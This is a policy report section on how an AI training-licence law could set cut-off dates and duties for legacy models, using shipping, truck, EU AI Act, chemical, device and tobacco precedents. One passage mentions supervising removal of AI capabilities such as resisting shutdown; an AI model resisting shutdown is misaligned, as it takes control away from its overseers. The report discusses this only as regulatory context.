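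Shipping offers a comparison between a rule that applies to every ship at once and one that depends on a ship's age. Since 2015, all ships in a zone along the North American coast have had to burn fuel with no more than 0.1% sulphur. The United States' *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023), submitted to the UN's shipping agency, cites a study of coastal monitoring sites in which fine-particle pollution from heavy ship fuel fell by 79% on average. A limit on nitrogen oxides in the same waters applies only to newer ships and has worked much less well.

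### Ships: the keels of 2015

The nitrogen oxide limit, called Tier III, is 80% below the original Tier I limit. In North American waters it applies to ships constructed on or after 1 January 2016. Under the treaty, the construction date is the day the shipyard lays the keel or reaches a similar stage.

Very little steel counts as a keel. Splash247's *Now you see them* gives the minimum as 50 tonnes or 1% of the ship's estimated structural mass, whichever is less. A ship with 20,000 tonnes of structure therefore needs only 50 tonnes, or 0.25%. TradeWinds (2016) reported that yards in China and Japan had placed up to 200 orders with themselves before the end of 2015, intending to sell the ships later without the new equipment. TradeWinds also reported, in a separate article, that yards laid keels early and stored them.

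EPA measured the result for the American submission by matching records of foreign-trade ships entering US ports in 2015 and 2021 with ship registers that list keel dates. Of the 9,518 ships that called in 2021, 2,150 had keels laid in 2015 and 8 had keels laid in 2016. Among them, only one of the 585 ships completed in 2016 had a keel laid that year, and 529 of the 532 completed in 2017 had keels laid at least two years earlier.

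EPA also compared the two fleets as a whole. The ships that called in 2021 were only a little older by completion date than those that called in 2015, but the share of port entrances made by ships with keels from the latest six years fell from 18% to 5%. If owners had merely stopped buying ships, or had sent only old ones to America, the completion dates would have shifted as much as the keel dates.

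A 2014 change to the treaty probably made things worse. Originally, a ship built from 2016 would have had to meet Tier III in any control area that governments created later. The change gave each future area its own, later date. EPA argues that this gave owners less reason to fit the equipment and encouraged them to keep older ships for North American routes. That may explain some of the low share in 2021, but not why yards laid so many keels in a single year.

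The North Sea has a similar rule with a date of 1 January 2021, as the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *NOx Tier III requirements in the North Sea Emission Control Area* sets out. For some newer areas, governments have changed the test. DNV's *New ECAS for the Canadian Arctic, Norwegian Sea and North-East Atlantic Ocean*, a notice from a company that certifies ships, describes a "three-date" rule. In the Norwegian Sea, a ship must meet Tier III if any of these applies:

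- its owner signed the building contract on or after 1 March 2026
- it has no contract, and the yard laid the keel on or after 1 September 2026
- the yard delivers it on or after 1 March 2030

A stored keel is therefore worth little without a buyer, and nothing if the ship isn't finished by 2030. *Emission Control Areas (ECAs)*, from ABS, another ship certifier, gives the example of a ship contracted in April 2026 whose keel is laid in August 2026. Tier III applies to it because of the contract date, even though the keel is laid before September.

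A training law could combine dates in the same way. A run would count as legacy only if, before the cut-off, the developer had registered it with its planned compute and used at least a quarter of that compute, and if the run finished within six months after the cut-off. Both thresholds are guesses, but they are far harder to fake than an hour of training.

### Trucks: buying before the 2007 standard

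American engine rules for heavy trucks, which applied from the 2007 model year, cut the soot limit by 90% and the nitrogen oxide limit by more than 90%. EPA expected the equipment needed to comply to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, which could be well over $100,000. Industry forecasts of the increase ranged from $7,000 to $10,000.

*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) analysed monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. It estimated how sales normally vary with the economy, the oil price, the season and the year, then compared actual sales around the time of the new standard with that estimate. Sales were about 4,452 trucks a month higher than expected in the seven months before the standard and 5,226 a month lower in the seven months after. The difference between those figures is within the margin of error, so buyers seem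 to have moved purchases forward without buying more trucks overall.

The published version, *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (2018), puts the total at 31,164 extra trucks (4,452 × 7) and the environmental damage over their lifetimes at up to $118 million. The glut of new trucks may have offset some of this harm by lowering freight rates and pushing the oldest and dirtiest trucks into retirement.

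The size of the rush is less certain than its existence. Oil prices rose 66% during 2007, which makes the effect of the standard hard to isolate. With a window of five months instead of seven, the estimate falls to 2,248 extra trucks a month, or about 11,000 in total. With six months, it rises to 7,376 a month, or about 44,000 in total.

The start date is also a problem. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins place the start of the standard in July 2007, but *2007 Truck Market*, a March 2007 trade article by Smith and Lockridge, describes buyers who had already shifted purchases into 2006, about 55,000 trucks by an industry estimate. Dealers had stocked up on trucks with the older engines, so sales could have stayed high for some months after factories switched engines. If so, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins may have measured only the end of the rush.

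Not everyone accepts that such rushes are normal. ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around several engine standards and concluded that production and sales data generally don't support the idea, although it found some significant effects. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected passenger vehicles as a comparison because the economy and oil prices affect them differently than heavy trucks. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before compliance with an earlier diesel standard, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong evidence of a rush before the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards.

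There was probably a rush before the 2007 standard, which was the most expensive of the four for manufacturers. A licensing office should therefore worry most about a rush when the new duties are costly or slow to meet. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or rewarding early compliance. An AI regulator could reward early compliance by guaranteeing a quick decision to developers who apply before they have to.

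### The cut-off, the commencement and the notice between them

Developers need time before the commencement date to prepare applications, and the regulator needs it to hire staff and write forms. They need much less time before the cut-off date, and allowing more mostly gives developers a chance to rush training runs ahead of it. A legislature can therefore give long notice of the duties and short notice of the cut-off.

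Governments adopted the Canadian Arctic control area at a meeting that ended on 4 October 2024, according to Marine Link (2024). Its nitrogen oxide limit covers ships with keels laid from 1 January 2025, but owners didn't have to comply until 1 March 2026. After adoption, shipyards had less than three months before the cut-off, and owners had almost 17 months to prepare to comply. Yards could have acted earlier, because the proposal was already public. Nobody appears to have measured how many keels yards laid between adoption and the cut-off.

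A legislature can also set the cut-off at the date a bill is announced. Finance ministers do this when they announce that a tax loophole will close at midnight and ask parliament to pass the law months later. Suppose a government publishes a licensing bill on 1 March 2027, parliament passes it in October, and the duties begin in 2028. If the cut-off is 1 March, a developer that starts a run in April gains no legacy status, though one that hears rumours of the bill in February could still start a run before the cut-off.

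Using a bill's introduction date as the cut-off works only if developers expect the bill to pass, and most bills in the US Congress don't. If the Sanders-Casar bill lapses in January and its sponsors reintroduce it, developers couldn't be sure which introduction would set the cut-off, or whether either would matter. An announcement date works better when the government has a reliable parliamentary majority. In Congress, the date a committee approves the bill would be fairer, since far fewer bills get that far.

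Legislators may also amend a bill after a developer has started a run. For example, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the bill's original threshold of 10^26 but above an amended threshold of 10^25. An amendment that extends the bill to more runs should have its own cut-off date, no earlier than the day legislators publish it.

### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the EU AI Act sets several cut-off dates for different kinds of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article in July 2026.

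| What the provider supplies | Legacy if on the market or in service before | What the provider of a legacy system owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI components of the EU's large border, visa and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing under the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly |
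| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing under the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The relevant high-risk date above | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

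artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives the dates for the large databases. EU officials must also take the Act into account whenever they evaluate those databases. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI apply to both old and new systems.

#### General-purpose models

A provider that put a general-purpose model on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 had to meet the Act's duties immediately. The third paragraph of *Article 111* gives providers of older models until 2 August 2027 to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* describes the extra time as a chance for suppliers to adapt their models. The Omnibus did not change either date.

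The Act goes by a model's release date, so the date of training makes no difference. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. It must have done most of the training before then, but on an ordinary reading of the Act GPT-5 was a new model and got no extra time to comply. The Commission could not fine such providers until 2 August 2026, so the difference mattered less in practice.

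#### High-risk systems and the Omnibus

Before the Omnibus, the cut-off for high-risk systems to gain legacy status was 2 August 2026, according to DATUREX's *Art. 111 AI Act*. The duties were due to begin that day for listed uses but on 2 August 2027 for regulated products, as the European Commission explained when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. A medical device with AI that reached the market in early 2027 would therefore have missed legacy status, even though the duties for such products would not yet have begun.

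The Omnibus closed this gap by tying the cut-off to the day the duties begin. It also postponed that day, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As a result, the period in which a system can become legacy grew by 16 months for listed uses and by two years for products. A company that first sells a hiring system to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

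The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old date. Companies had known about the proposal since November but couldn't be certain of its final form, so those that prepared on time may have spent money earlier than they needed to. Repeated delays would encourage companies to put off preparing.

The Omnibus also explains what counts as a system already on the market. Under its preamble, if a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model keep the exemption as long as the design stays unchanged. A single early sale could therefore exempt thousands of later units. This resembles the keel rule, but the provider needs a working product to sell, whereas the keel rule requires only 50 tonnes of steel.

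A training licence could reasonably copy the idea of separate deadlines for separate duties. But it couldn't use the date a model reaches the market to decide which rules apply, because that date comes after the training the licence is supposed to control.

### A four-month run under twelve months' notice

Suppose a legislature passes a licensing law on 1 January 2027, with both the cut-off and the commencement on 1 January 2028 and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer has 25,000 of the chips from the earlier examples and trains for four months:

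25,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (1.05 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a training run is just large enough to need a licence, and the developer then spends three months on post-training and testing before release. The latest day the run can start and still get legacy status depends on which event the statute uses to decide which rules apply.

| Event that must come before the cut-off | Time from the start of the run | Latest start | Time left to start after the law passes |
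| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | None | 31 December 2027 | 12 months |
| End of the main run | 4 months | 1 September 2027 | 8 months |
| First release | 7 months | 1 June 2027 | 5 months |

If the test is first internal use, the answer depends on when staff first try a checkpoint. Under every test, the time a developer has left to start a run is the notice before the cut-off minus the time from the start of the run to the event that the test uses. Twelve months' notice is enough for a developer to plan a new run after the law passes and even release the model before the cut-off. With three months' notice, a new four-month run couldn't finish in time. But 50,000 chips could do the same work in two months, so the legislature should base the notice on the fastest run that a rich company could manage.

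Rushing has a price, because training methods keep improving. At threefold improvement a year, one of the rates used earlier, a developer that waited four months could build an equally good model with

3^(−1/3) ≈ 69% of the compute

At $2 per chip-hour, the four-month run costs about $146 million, so waiting would save about $45 million. Leaving the same chips idle during a 60-day licence review would cost $72 million. A developer with no other work for the chips would therefore save money by rushing, while one with other work would do better to wait and apply for a licence.

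Now suppose the legislature moves the cut-off to 1 January 2027, the day the law passes, and keeps commencement at 1 January 2028. A run from February to May 2027 would count as new but would finish before anyone needed a licence. Officials can't sensibly require permission for training that has already finished, but they could require the developer to register and test the model from January 2028, and to get a licence before training it further.

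### Runs in progress on the commencement date

The first section's example run, which starts on 1 November 2027 and ends on 1 March 2028, would be about halfway through on commencement day. On the same 25,000 chips, it would have used about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP by then and would pass 10^26 FLOP on 24 February.

The second half of the run would also come to about 5.2 × 10^25, so the run would never reach the threshold if the regulator counted only the compute used after commencement. The statute should apply to the run's planned total, including compute used before commencement. Otherwise a developer would need permission on 24 February to continue a run it had always intended to finish.

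Exempting every run in progress would be simple, but it would reward developers who made a token start before the rules took effect, and might let them keep one "run" going for years. Stopping every run on commencement day would be safer, and developers could later resume from checkpoints, but their chips could stand idle during the review. Many companies would also need decisions on the same day from a newly opened office.

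A temporary permission would avoid most of this. The regulator could accept applications from July 2027. Anyone who files a complete application by 2 November, 60 days before commencement, could continue training until the regulator decides. The developer in the example would have to apply within a day or so of starting, which is reasonable because it would have planned the run months earlier. A developer that applied late would have to pause.

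The permission should not become a licence by default if officials are slow. It could carry the same storage and testing conditions as a full licence, and it should end when the run reaches the total the developer declared. The regulator could order a pause at any point if test results were alarming. The developer would then still need a decision before training the model further.

### Legal limits on retroactive duties

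In the United States, the Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was legal when it was done, so Congress couldn't jail someone in 2028 for lawfully training a model in 2026. It has more freedom to impose civil duties retroactively, but courts assume that a statute applies only to the future unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A regulator needs express authority from Congress to make retroactive rules.

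The Supreme Court has accepted some backdated laws. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), it upheld a tax change that reached back a little over a year. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it blocked a law that made a former coal company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades before. A licensing cut-off set a few months before the law passes looks much more like the tax change in *Carlton*.

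EU law forbids retroactive criminal penalties. New EU rules can generally apply to the future effects of an existing situation, but courts may protect people who reasonably relied on an official assurance.

Most choices of date don't require truly retroactive duties. Requiring a licence to continue a run after commencement regulates future conduct, even if the run began earlier. A cut-off at the date a bill is announced also regulates future conduct, as long as it only decides which runs count as new and nobody is penalised for what they did before the duties began.

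## Deciding what legacy systems owe

The cut-off date determines which systems count as legacy. The legislature then has to decide what the owners of those systems must do. Owners can't get permission for training that is already over, but a licence also carries continuing conditions, such as secure storage, testing and incident reports. The legislature can apply all, some or none of these conditions to legacy systems.

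### Six ways to treat an existing system

| Treatment | What the owner must do | If the regulator never acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent exemption | Nothing | The exemption continues | A house that stands closer to the road than a newer zoning rule allows |
| Exemption with registration | Tell the regulator that the system exists | The exemption continues | Chemicals on the American market in the 1970s |
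| Exemption with a sunset | Nothing until a fixed date, then comply or stop | The exemption ends on that date | The EU's border and visa databases, until the end of 2030 |
| Reduced duties | Meet some of the new requirements | The owner never faces the rest | Cigarettes on sale in the United States in February 2007 |
| Full duties after a grace period | Prepare, then meet every requirement that can still apply | Full duties begin on the fixed date | Older general-purpose models in the EU, from August 2027 |
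| Withdrawal | Take the system out of use | The system stays in use, unless the statute itself orders withdrawal | Surgical mesh for prolapse, in 2019 |

A sunset and a grace period both end on a fixed date, but a sunset lets the owner run an old system for most of its useful life, while a grace period gives the owner only the time needed to comply.

A legislature can also combine these treatments. For example, it could require registration immediately, testing within six months, and full compliance or retirement within two years.

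### Reasons for relief

The usual argument for relief is that developers relied on earlier law. A developer that spent $139 million on a lawful run, the cost of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example, might have spent the money differently if it had expected a new law to make the model unusable. Its customers may have relied on the model too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

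AI developers have a weaker claim than most, because they have heard calls for licensing since at least May 2023. They could cite Executive Order 14409, which expressly ruled out a licensing requirement in June 2026, but that order limits what officials may do under it, and no president can promise that Congress won't pass a licensing law.

The difficulty of refitting is a stronger argument. Installing sprinklers in an old hotel may mean opening every ceiling, while the builder of a new hotel can put the pipes in before the ceilings go up. Similarly, a developer can leave dangerous biology papers out of a new model's training data at little expense, but can't remove what a finished model learned from them without retraining it.

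Relief for existing products also helps laws pass. Their makers can lobby against a bill, while many of the companies that will later face the full rule don't exist yet. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that exempted cigarettes already on sale. Critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after the company's main brand. The exemption may have helped win Philip Morris's support, though nobody can say whether the law would have passed without it.

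### Kaplow's case against relief

A company that builds a factory may lose money because fuel prices rise or a competitor invents something better. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about future law is much like these other uncertainties, which governments normally leave to the market.

Relief for existing models also changes what companies do before a law passes. A developer that expects an exemption has less reason to build its models to meet a likely future rule. Without that expectation, it might keep better records, store its weights more securely, or put off a risky run.

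This argument holds only if markets can handle the risk and the new rule is an improvement. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, points out that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable. A new law can hit every insured company on the same day, whereas a fire usually burns down one insured house. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat milder than if insurance were available.

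For AI, the missing insurance matters more to the founder of a start-up with a single model than to a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies. If a new law makes one model worthless, the fund can absorb the loss but the founder can't. That is a reason to give small developers more time, but it doesn't justify exempting the largest companies.

### Shavell's test for an exemption

An exemption can be the best policy even when the new rule is right for everyone else. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules of the time. If a cheaper and better scrubber comes on the market, a new factory should install it. The old factory would have to buy the new scrubber, remove its existing one and perhaps alter the building, and the public would gain only the improvement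 over the old scrubber.

Shavell puts numbers on the choice. Suppose a company already has a device that keeps the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7%. A new device costs $20,000 and would lower the risk to 5%. The reduction in expected harm is

(7% − 5%) × $700,000 = $14,000

which is less than the price, so the company should keep the old device. Now suppose the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4%. The reduction is then $27,000, and the company should switch.

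Switching may have other costs. If the company in the second case also had to spend $8,000 on alterations, the total would be $30,000 and it should keep the old device after all. Money from selling the old device, or saved on maintaining it, favours the switch. Putting these together, an exemption is worthwhile when

new device + switching costs − resale value − upkeep of old device > reduction in expected harm

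The test has conditions, and several of them count against exempting AI models.

Different rules for old and new systems are justified only if the precaution is durable. A scrubber keeps working for years after the company has paid for it, but checking a storage tank for leaks costs about the same each week whatever the owner did last year, so the owners of old and new tanks should follow the same inspection rules. Most continuing conditions of a training licence, including monitoring, incident reports and access controls, are recurring precautions like the inspections, while the choice of training data is a lasting one like the scrubber.

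The company must also have taken some precaution already. If the old factory has no scrubber, installing one brings the full benefit of a scrubber, not just the improvement over an older one. Shavell would then allow an exemption only if fitting the scrubber to an existing factory costs enough extra to outweigh that benefit. A legacy model whose developer never tested it for dangerous abilities is like the factory with no scrubber.

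The argument applies to rules that prescribe a precaution. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the company already has a reason to make the right choice and needs no exemption. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so strict liability works poorly for catastrophes.

Finally, the regulator needs to know both the cost of refitting an AI model and the harm to expect from it. Companies know their own refitting costs but have an interest in exaggerating them, and estimates of the expected harm are mostly guesswork.

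Shavell is sceptical of reliance as a separate argument. Its supporters fear that people will avoid worthwhile activities if standards may rise later. He replies that a little discouragement isn't necessarily bad, because companies that comply with a standard don't pay for the harm they still cause and so tend to do too much of a risky activity anyway.

He replies to Kaplow that a well-designed exemption doesn't obstruct a good rule, because the regulator grants it only where compliance would cost more than it is worth. That is true by definition, but three American laws suggest that legislatures often grant exemptions on other grounds.

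### Chemicals: 62,000 on a list

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but it let chemicals already on the market stay there. This was an exemption with registration, because the EPA compiled an inventory of about 62,000 existing chemicals. The inventory was mainly a list of names, with little evidence about safety.

EPA could order tests and restrict old chemicals, but Congress made both difficult. To require tests, the agency generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, which was hard to do without tests. To restrict a chemical, it had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy.

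The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%, and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power to do so. EPA knew more than these counts suggest, because companies had voluntarily provided basic data on many widely used chemicals since 1998.

Asbestos shows how much protection the exemption gave. EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991, partly because EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. EPA didn't ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States until March 2024.

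Congress reformed the law in 2016. It removed the least-burdensome test, made it easier for EPA to order tests, and told the agency to judge whether a chemical is safe before considering the cost of restricting it. EPA must now keep at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way and finish each within three and a half years. Companies also had to tell EPA which chemicals they had made or imported in the previous ten years. By early 2019 the inventory had grown to 86,228 chemicals, but only 40,655, or 47%, were still in use.

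The deadlines helped. By the end of 2024, EPA had issued final rules for five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated, as many as it had restricted in the law's first three decades. The backlog is still enormous:

40,655 ÷ 20 × 3.5 years ≈ 7,100 years

Most of these chemicals are probably harmless enough never to need a full evaluation. But the figure shows why an agency can't review the members of a large legacy class one by one, and why the inventory should have recorded some evidence of risk from the start.

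### Medical devices: old products and their descendants

Under the 1976 medical device law, by contrast, high-risk devices already on the market would eventually need full premarket approval, but only after FDA issued a rule calling for it. Until then, manufacturers could keep selling them. New devices that closely resembled them could also reach the market through the cheaper 510(k) route.

FDA was slow to issue the rules. In 1990 Congress told it to decide whether each remaining type should move to a lower class or go through full approval. GAO found in 2009 that FDA still had not finished. It also found that between 2003 and 2007, decades after the cut-off, FDA had cleared 228 new high-risk devices through the less demanding route, each benefiting from the exemption for an old device.

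Metal-on-metal hip replacements were among the device types still waiting. In 2005 FDA cleared one made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, without requiring a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and many had begun to fail early. FDA required full approval for this kind of hip in February 2016, almost 40 years after the law passed. By the deadline for applications that May, no company was selling one in the United States.

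Some delay was reasonable because FDA had limited staff and a sudden demand for clinical trials could have taken useful devices away from patients. A fixed date for each type of device, with an extension if patients had no alternative, would have dealt with that problem. Instead, FDA left the work unfinished, and the exemption lasted for decades.

An AI law could repeat this mistake if it exempted new models that are "substantially similar" to legacy ones. Developers would describe each new model as similar to an exempt one, and after a few generations the latest model could be far more capable than anything on the market at the cut-off date.

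### Tobacco: one day in February 2007

Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which became law in June 2009, a new tobacco product generally needs FDA's permission before sale, but anything on the American market on 15 February 2007 does not. Because that cutoff is the day the bill's sponsors introduced it, companies couldn't rush out new cigarettes during the two years of debate and keep them on sale as legacy products.

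Legacy cigarettes don't need permission, but other rules still apply to them. FDA can set standards for all cigarettes, and the Act's own ban on fruit and sweet flavours took effect three months after it passed. Manufacturers also have to register, list their ingredients and pay fees. Of the three laws, this one gives the most sensible relief, because it exempts legacy products only from a decision that would have had to be made before they existed.

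The rule for products introduced between the two dates worked less well. A company that introduced a cigarette after February 2007 could keep selling it if it filed a report by 22 March 2011 claiming that the cigarette was substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA received more than 3,000 reports, most of them close to the deadline. It made its first decisions on equivalence reports in June 2013, on six products, and didn't order any of the cigarettes already on sale off the market until February 2014. In 2018 it said it would stop reviewing a large group of reports on products that seemed unlikely to raise new health questions, which made the temporary permission to sell those products permanent.

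The exemption also puts the lighter duty on cigarettes, which are almost certainly more dangerous than e-cigarettes. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on the American market in February 2007, so their makers need the FDA's permission. Makers of ordinary cigarettes that were on sale then don't. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, and most health agencies consider e-cigarettes less harmful, though not safe.

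E-cigarettes also show what can go wrong with a grace period. When FDA extended its rules to them in August 2016, it let products already on sale stay there while their makers prepared applications. FDA postponed the original deadline from 2018 to 2022, but health groups sued and a court moved it up to 2020. Companies eventually applied for more than six million products. A grace period needs an end date that the agency can't easily move, and a limit on how many nearly identical products one company can submit.

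### Hosted models and released weights

A legacy rule can require much more for a hosted model than for one whose weights the developer has released. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. Once the weights are released, anyone can download a copy of the model and run it on their own computers.

#### Hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests, or shut off access to it, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would require leading developers to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Such a duty suits legacy models because it requires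 changes to the servers, not to the model.

Shavell's test helps to decide which other duties to apply. Take a hosted legacy model with three years of service left, and assume, purely for illustration, that it has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. Monitoring and regular tests cost $3 million a year and halve that chance:

0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million a year

That is worth requiring. Retraining the model on safer data would cost $139 million and, let's say, remove half of the remaining risk:

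0.05% × $10 billion × 3 years = $15 million

So the regulator should require monitoring and tests but not retraining. If the accident cost a hundred times as much, retraining would be worthwhile too, though at that level of risk the developer should probably withdraw the model first.

A sunset on the exemption places fairly little burden on developers of hosted models, because they retire these models anyway. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. A two-year exemption would therefore cover most of a typical model's commercial life.

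Retiring a model from service doesn't delete it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of models it has publicly released, and any developer may use an old model internally or as the starting point for a new one. The duty to store weights securely should therefore last as long as the weights exist.

#### Released weights

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2023, a few months after Meta released Llama 2, one popular version had about half a million downloads, and Hugging Face listed more than 3,000 models with "Llama-2" in their names. An official could order Meta and Hugging Face to take the files down, which would stop many casual users, but a determined user could get a copy from someone else.

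The law can still require the original developer to register the model, test it for dangerous abilities, publish warnings and stop offering new downloads if the results are bad. It could also require cloud providers to report customers who use very large amounts of compute to train an old model further. But a developer could not meet a duty to monitor every copy. Officials would either punish the company for something it can't do or learn to ignore the breach, and the habit of ignoring breaches could spread to duties that matter.

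Withdrawing a model from download sites also does little good if an equally capable one is available elsewhere. It helps most when the model is the first openly available one with a dangerous ability and few people have copied it.

Lighter treatment for released weights creates a loophole. If hosted legacy models face monitoring and a sunset while released ones face almost no requirements, a developer could escape the heavier duties by publishing its weights just before the cut-off. The legislature can prevent this by giving the lighter treatment only to weights published before the bill was made public. Anyone who publishes later would remain responsible for that decision.

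### What the proposals say about existing models

In 2023, critics of an early draft by the Center for AI Policy asked whether thousands of people who had adapted Llama 2 would need licences. A member of the organisation replied that it would make sure to exempt existing open-source models. He said the aim was to stop open models from advancing further, and agreed that withdrawing those already released was intractable.

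That position is realistic, but a reply in an online discussion has no legal force. Under the Center's 2024 bill, anyone holding the weights of an old model would need a possession permit if the model counted as high-concern, unless the text clearly exempted it. Whether a model is high-concern depends on its capabilities, which people can discover years after its release.

The Sanders-Casar bill mostly regulates developers' future actions. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. This implies that released systems could stay in use in the form they had when the pause began. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

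In this report's terms, that is a temporary exemption from approval plus a freeze on changes. The freeze is a clever way to stop developers from turning an exempt model into a new one, but developers often fix safety problems by fine-tuning. If someone found a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a nerve agent, a strict freeze would prevent the developer from training the model to refuse. The developer could only filter requests or shut the service down. The statute should let developers make safety fixes if they notify the regulator.

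Existing systems could also be withdrawn. The new department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown. The summary also defines superintelligence to include a system that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, a developer could lose a legacy model because of what a modified version might do.

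None of these accounts explains what happens to released systems after the pause ends. The Los Angeles Times describes approval as a step before deployment, which doesn't fit a system that millions of people already use. If the bill's text doesn't settle this, the department's rules would have to, and they should set a date by which every covered system must have approval or shut down.

### Is age a fair guide to risk?

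Legislatures exempt old products partly because they seem familiar. This reasoning has some merit for AI, because a model from 2023 is usually much weaker than one from 2026, and years of public use have revealed many of its faults.

But a cut-off date also exempts the newest existing models, which can be very dangerous. OpenAI announced in September 2026, in "Path to Astra", that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its own safety framework, for cyber capabilities. Under a law with a cut-off of 1 January 2028, Astra would be a legacy system. A rival that trained a weaker model a month after the cut-off would need a licence if the run was large enough, while OpenAI would not need one for Astra, the same odd result as with cigarettes and e-cigarettes.

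A good record is also less reassuring for a model than for a machine. People used the early chatbots mainly for writing and answering questions. If a company now connects one of those models to software that lets it run programs and send emails, its years of harmless conversation are weak evidence of how it will behave.

A regulator can reasonably excuse a developer from seeking permission for a training run that is already over, but a model's age shouldn't decide anything else. A better rule would require developers to put every legacy model above the compute threshold through the same tests as a new one within six months. A model with no dangerous abilities could then keep its registration-only exemption until a fixed expiry date. The developer of a dangerous hosted model would have to meet the full continuing conditions at once or withdraw it. If a dangerous model's weights had already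 been released, the regulator could order an end to official downloads and warn the organisations most at risk.

This is feasible for AI, as it never was for chemicals, because there are so few models to review. At two sets of test results a month, an agency could review all 55 models that Epoch AI lists as probably or possibly above 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years, or sooner if developers had already retired some of them. It should start with the most capable models, not the oldest. The exemption should end on its fixed date even if the agency falls behind, with a short extension only for a developer that submitted its results on time.

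## What exemptions for old systems do to investment

An exemption for legacy systems can also discourage investment in new ones, because a company can avoid the cost of a licence by keeping its old system in use. Economists call this incentive new-source bias, because they studied it mainly in rules for sources of pollution. It can leave the public with older, more harmful equipment than a uniform rule would, and occasionally with more harm than no rule at all.

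### The replacement calculation

Suppose a company owns an AI system that earns 100 a year, and a replacement would earn 130. The replacement costs 50 to build, and either system would stay in use for three years. Ignoring interest, the company gains

(130 − 100) × 3 = 90

by replacing the old system. That is more than 50, so it should go ahead.

Now suppose the law requires a licence for new systems only, and the fees, tests and delay cost 45. Replacement then costs 95, and the company keeps the old system. If the law also imposes the 45 on the old system, the company pays it either way, so the charge no longer affects the choice.

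| Rule | Three-year earnings after costs if the company keeps the old system | If it replaces the system now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No licence | 300 | 340 | Replace |
| Licence for new systems only | 300 | 295 | Keep |
| Licence for both | 255 | 295 | Replace |

In general, the company replaces a system when

extra yearly earnings × years of use > build cost + licence cost for the new system − licence cost for the old one

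The bias toward keeping old systems depends only on how much more it costs to license a new system than an old one. A strict rule creates no bias if it costs old and new systems the same, but even a mild rule can prevent a barely worthwhile replacement if it applies only to new systems. A legislature can therefore reduce the bias by making licences for new systems cheaper or by tightening the requirements on legacy systems.

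### Cars and the 1981 emission standards

The economist Howard Gruenspecht studied this effect in American cars in 1982. Owners usually scrap a car when a repair would cost more than it adds to the car's value. For example, an old car might be worth $200 as scrap and $700 after a $600 repair. The repair adds only $500, so the owner scraps the car. If stricter standards make new cars more expensive, more people look for used ones and used prices rise. If the repaired car would now sell for $850, the repair adds $650, so the owner makes it and the car stays on the road.

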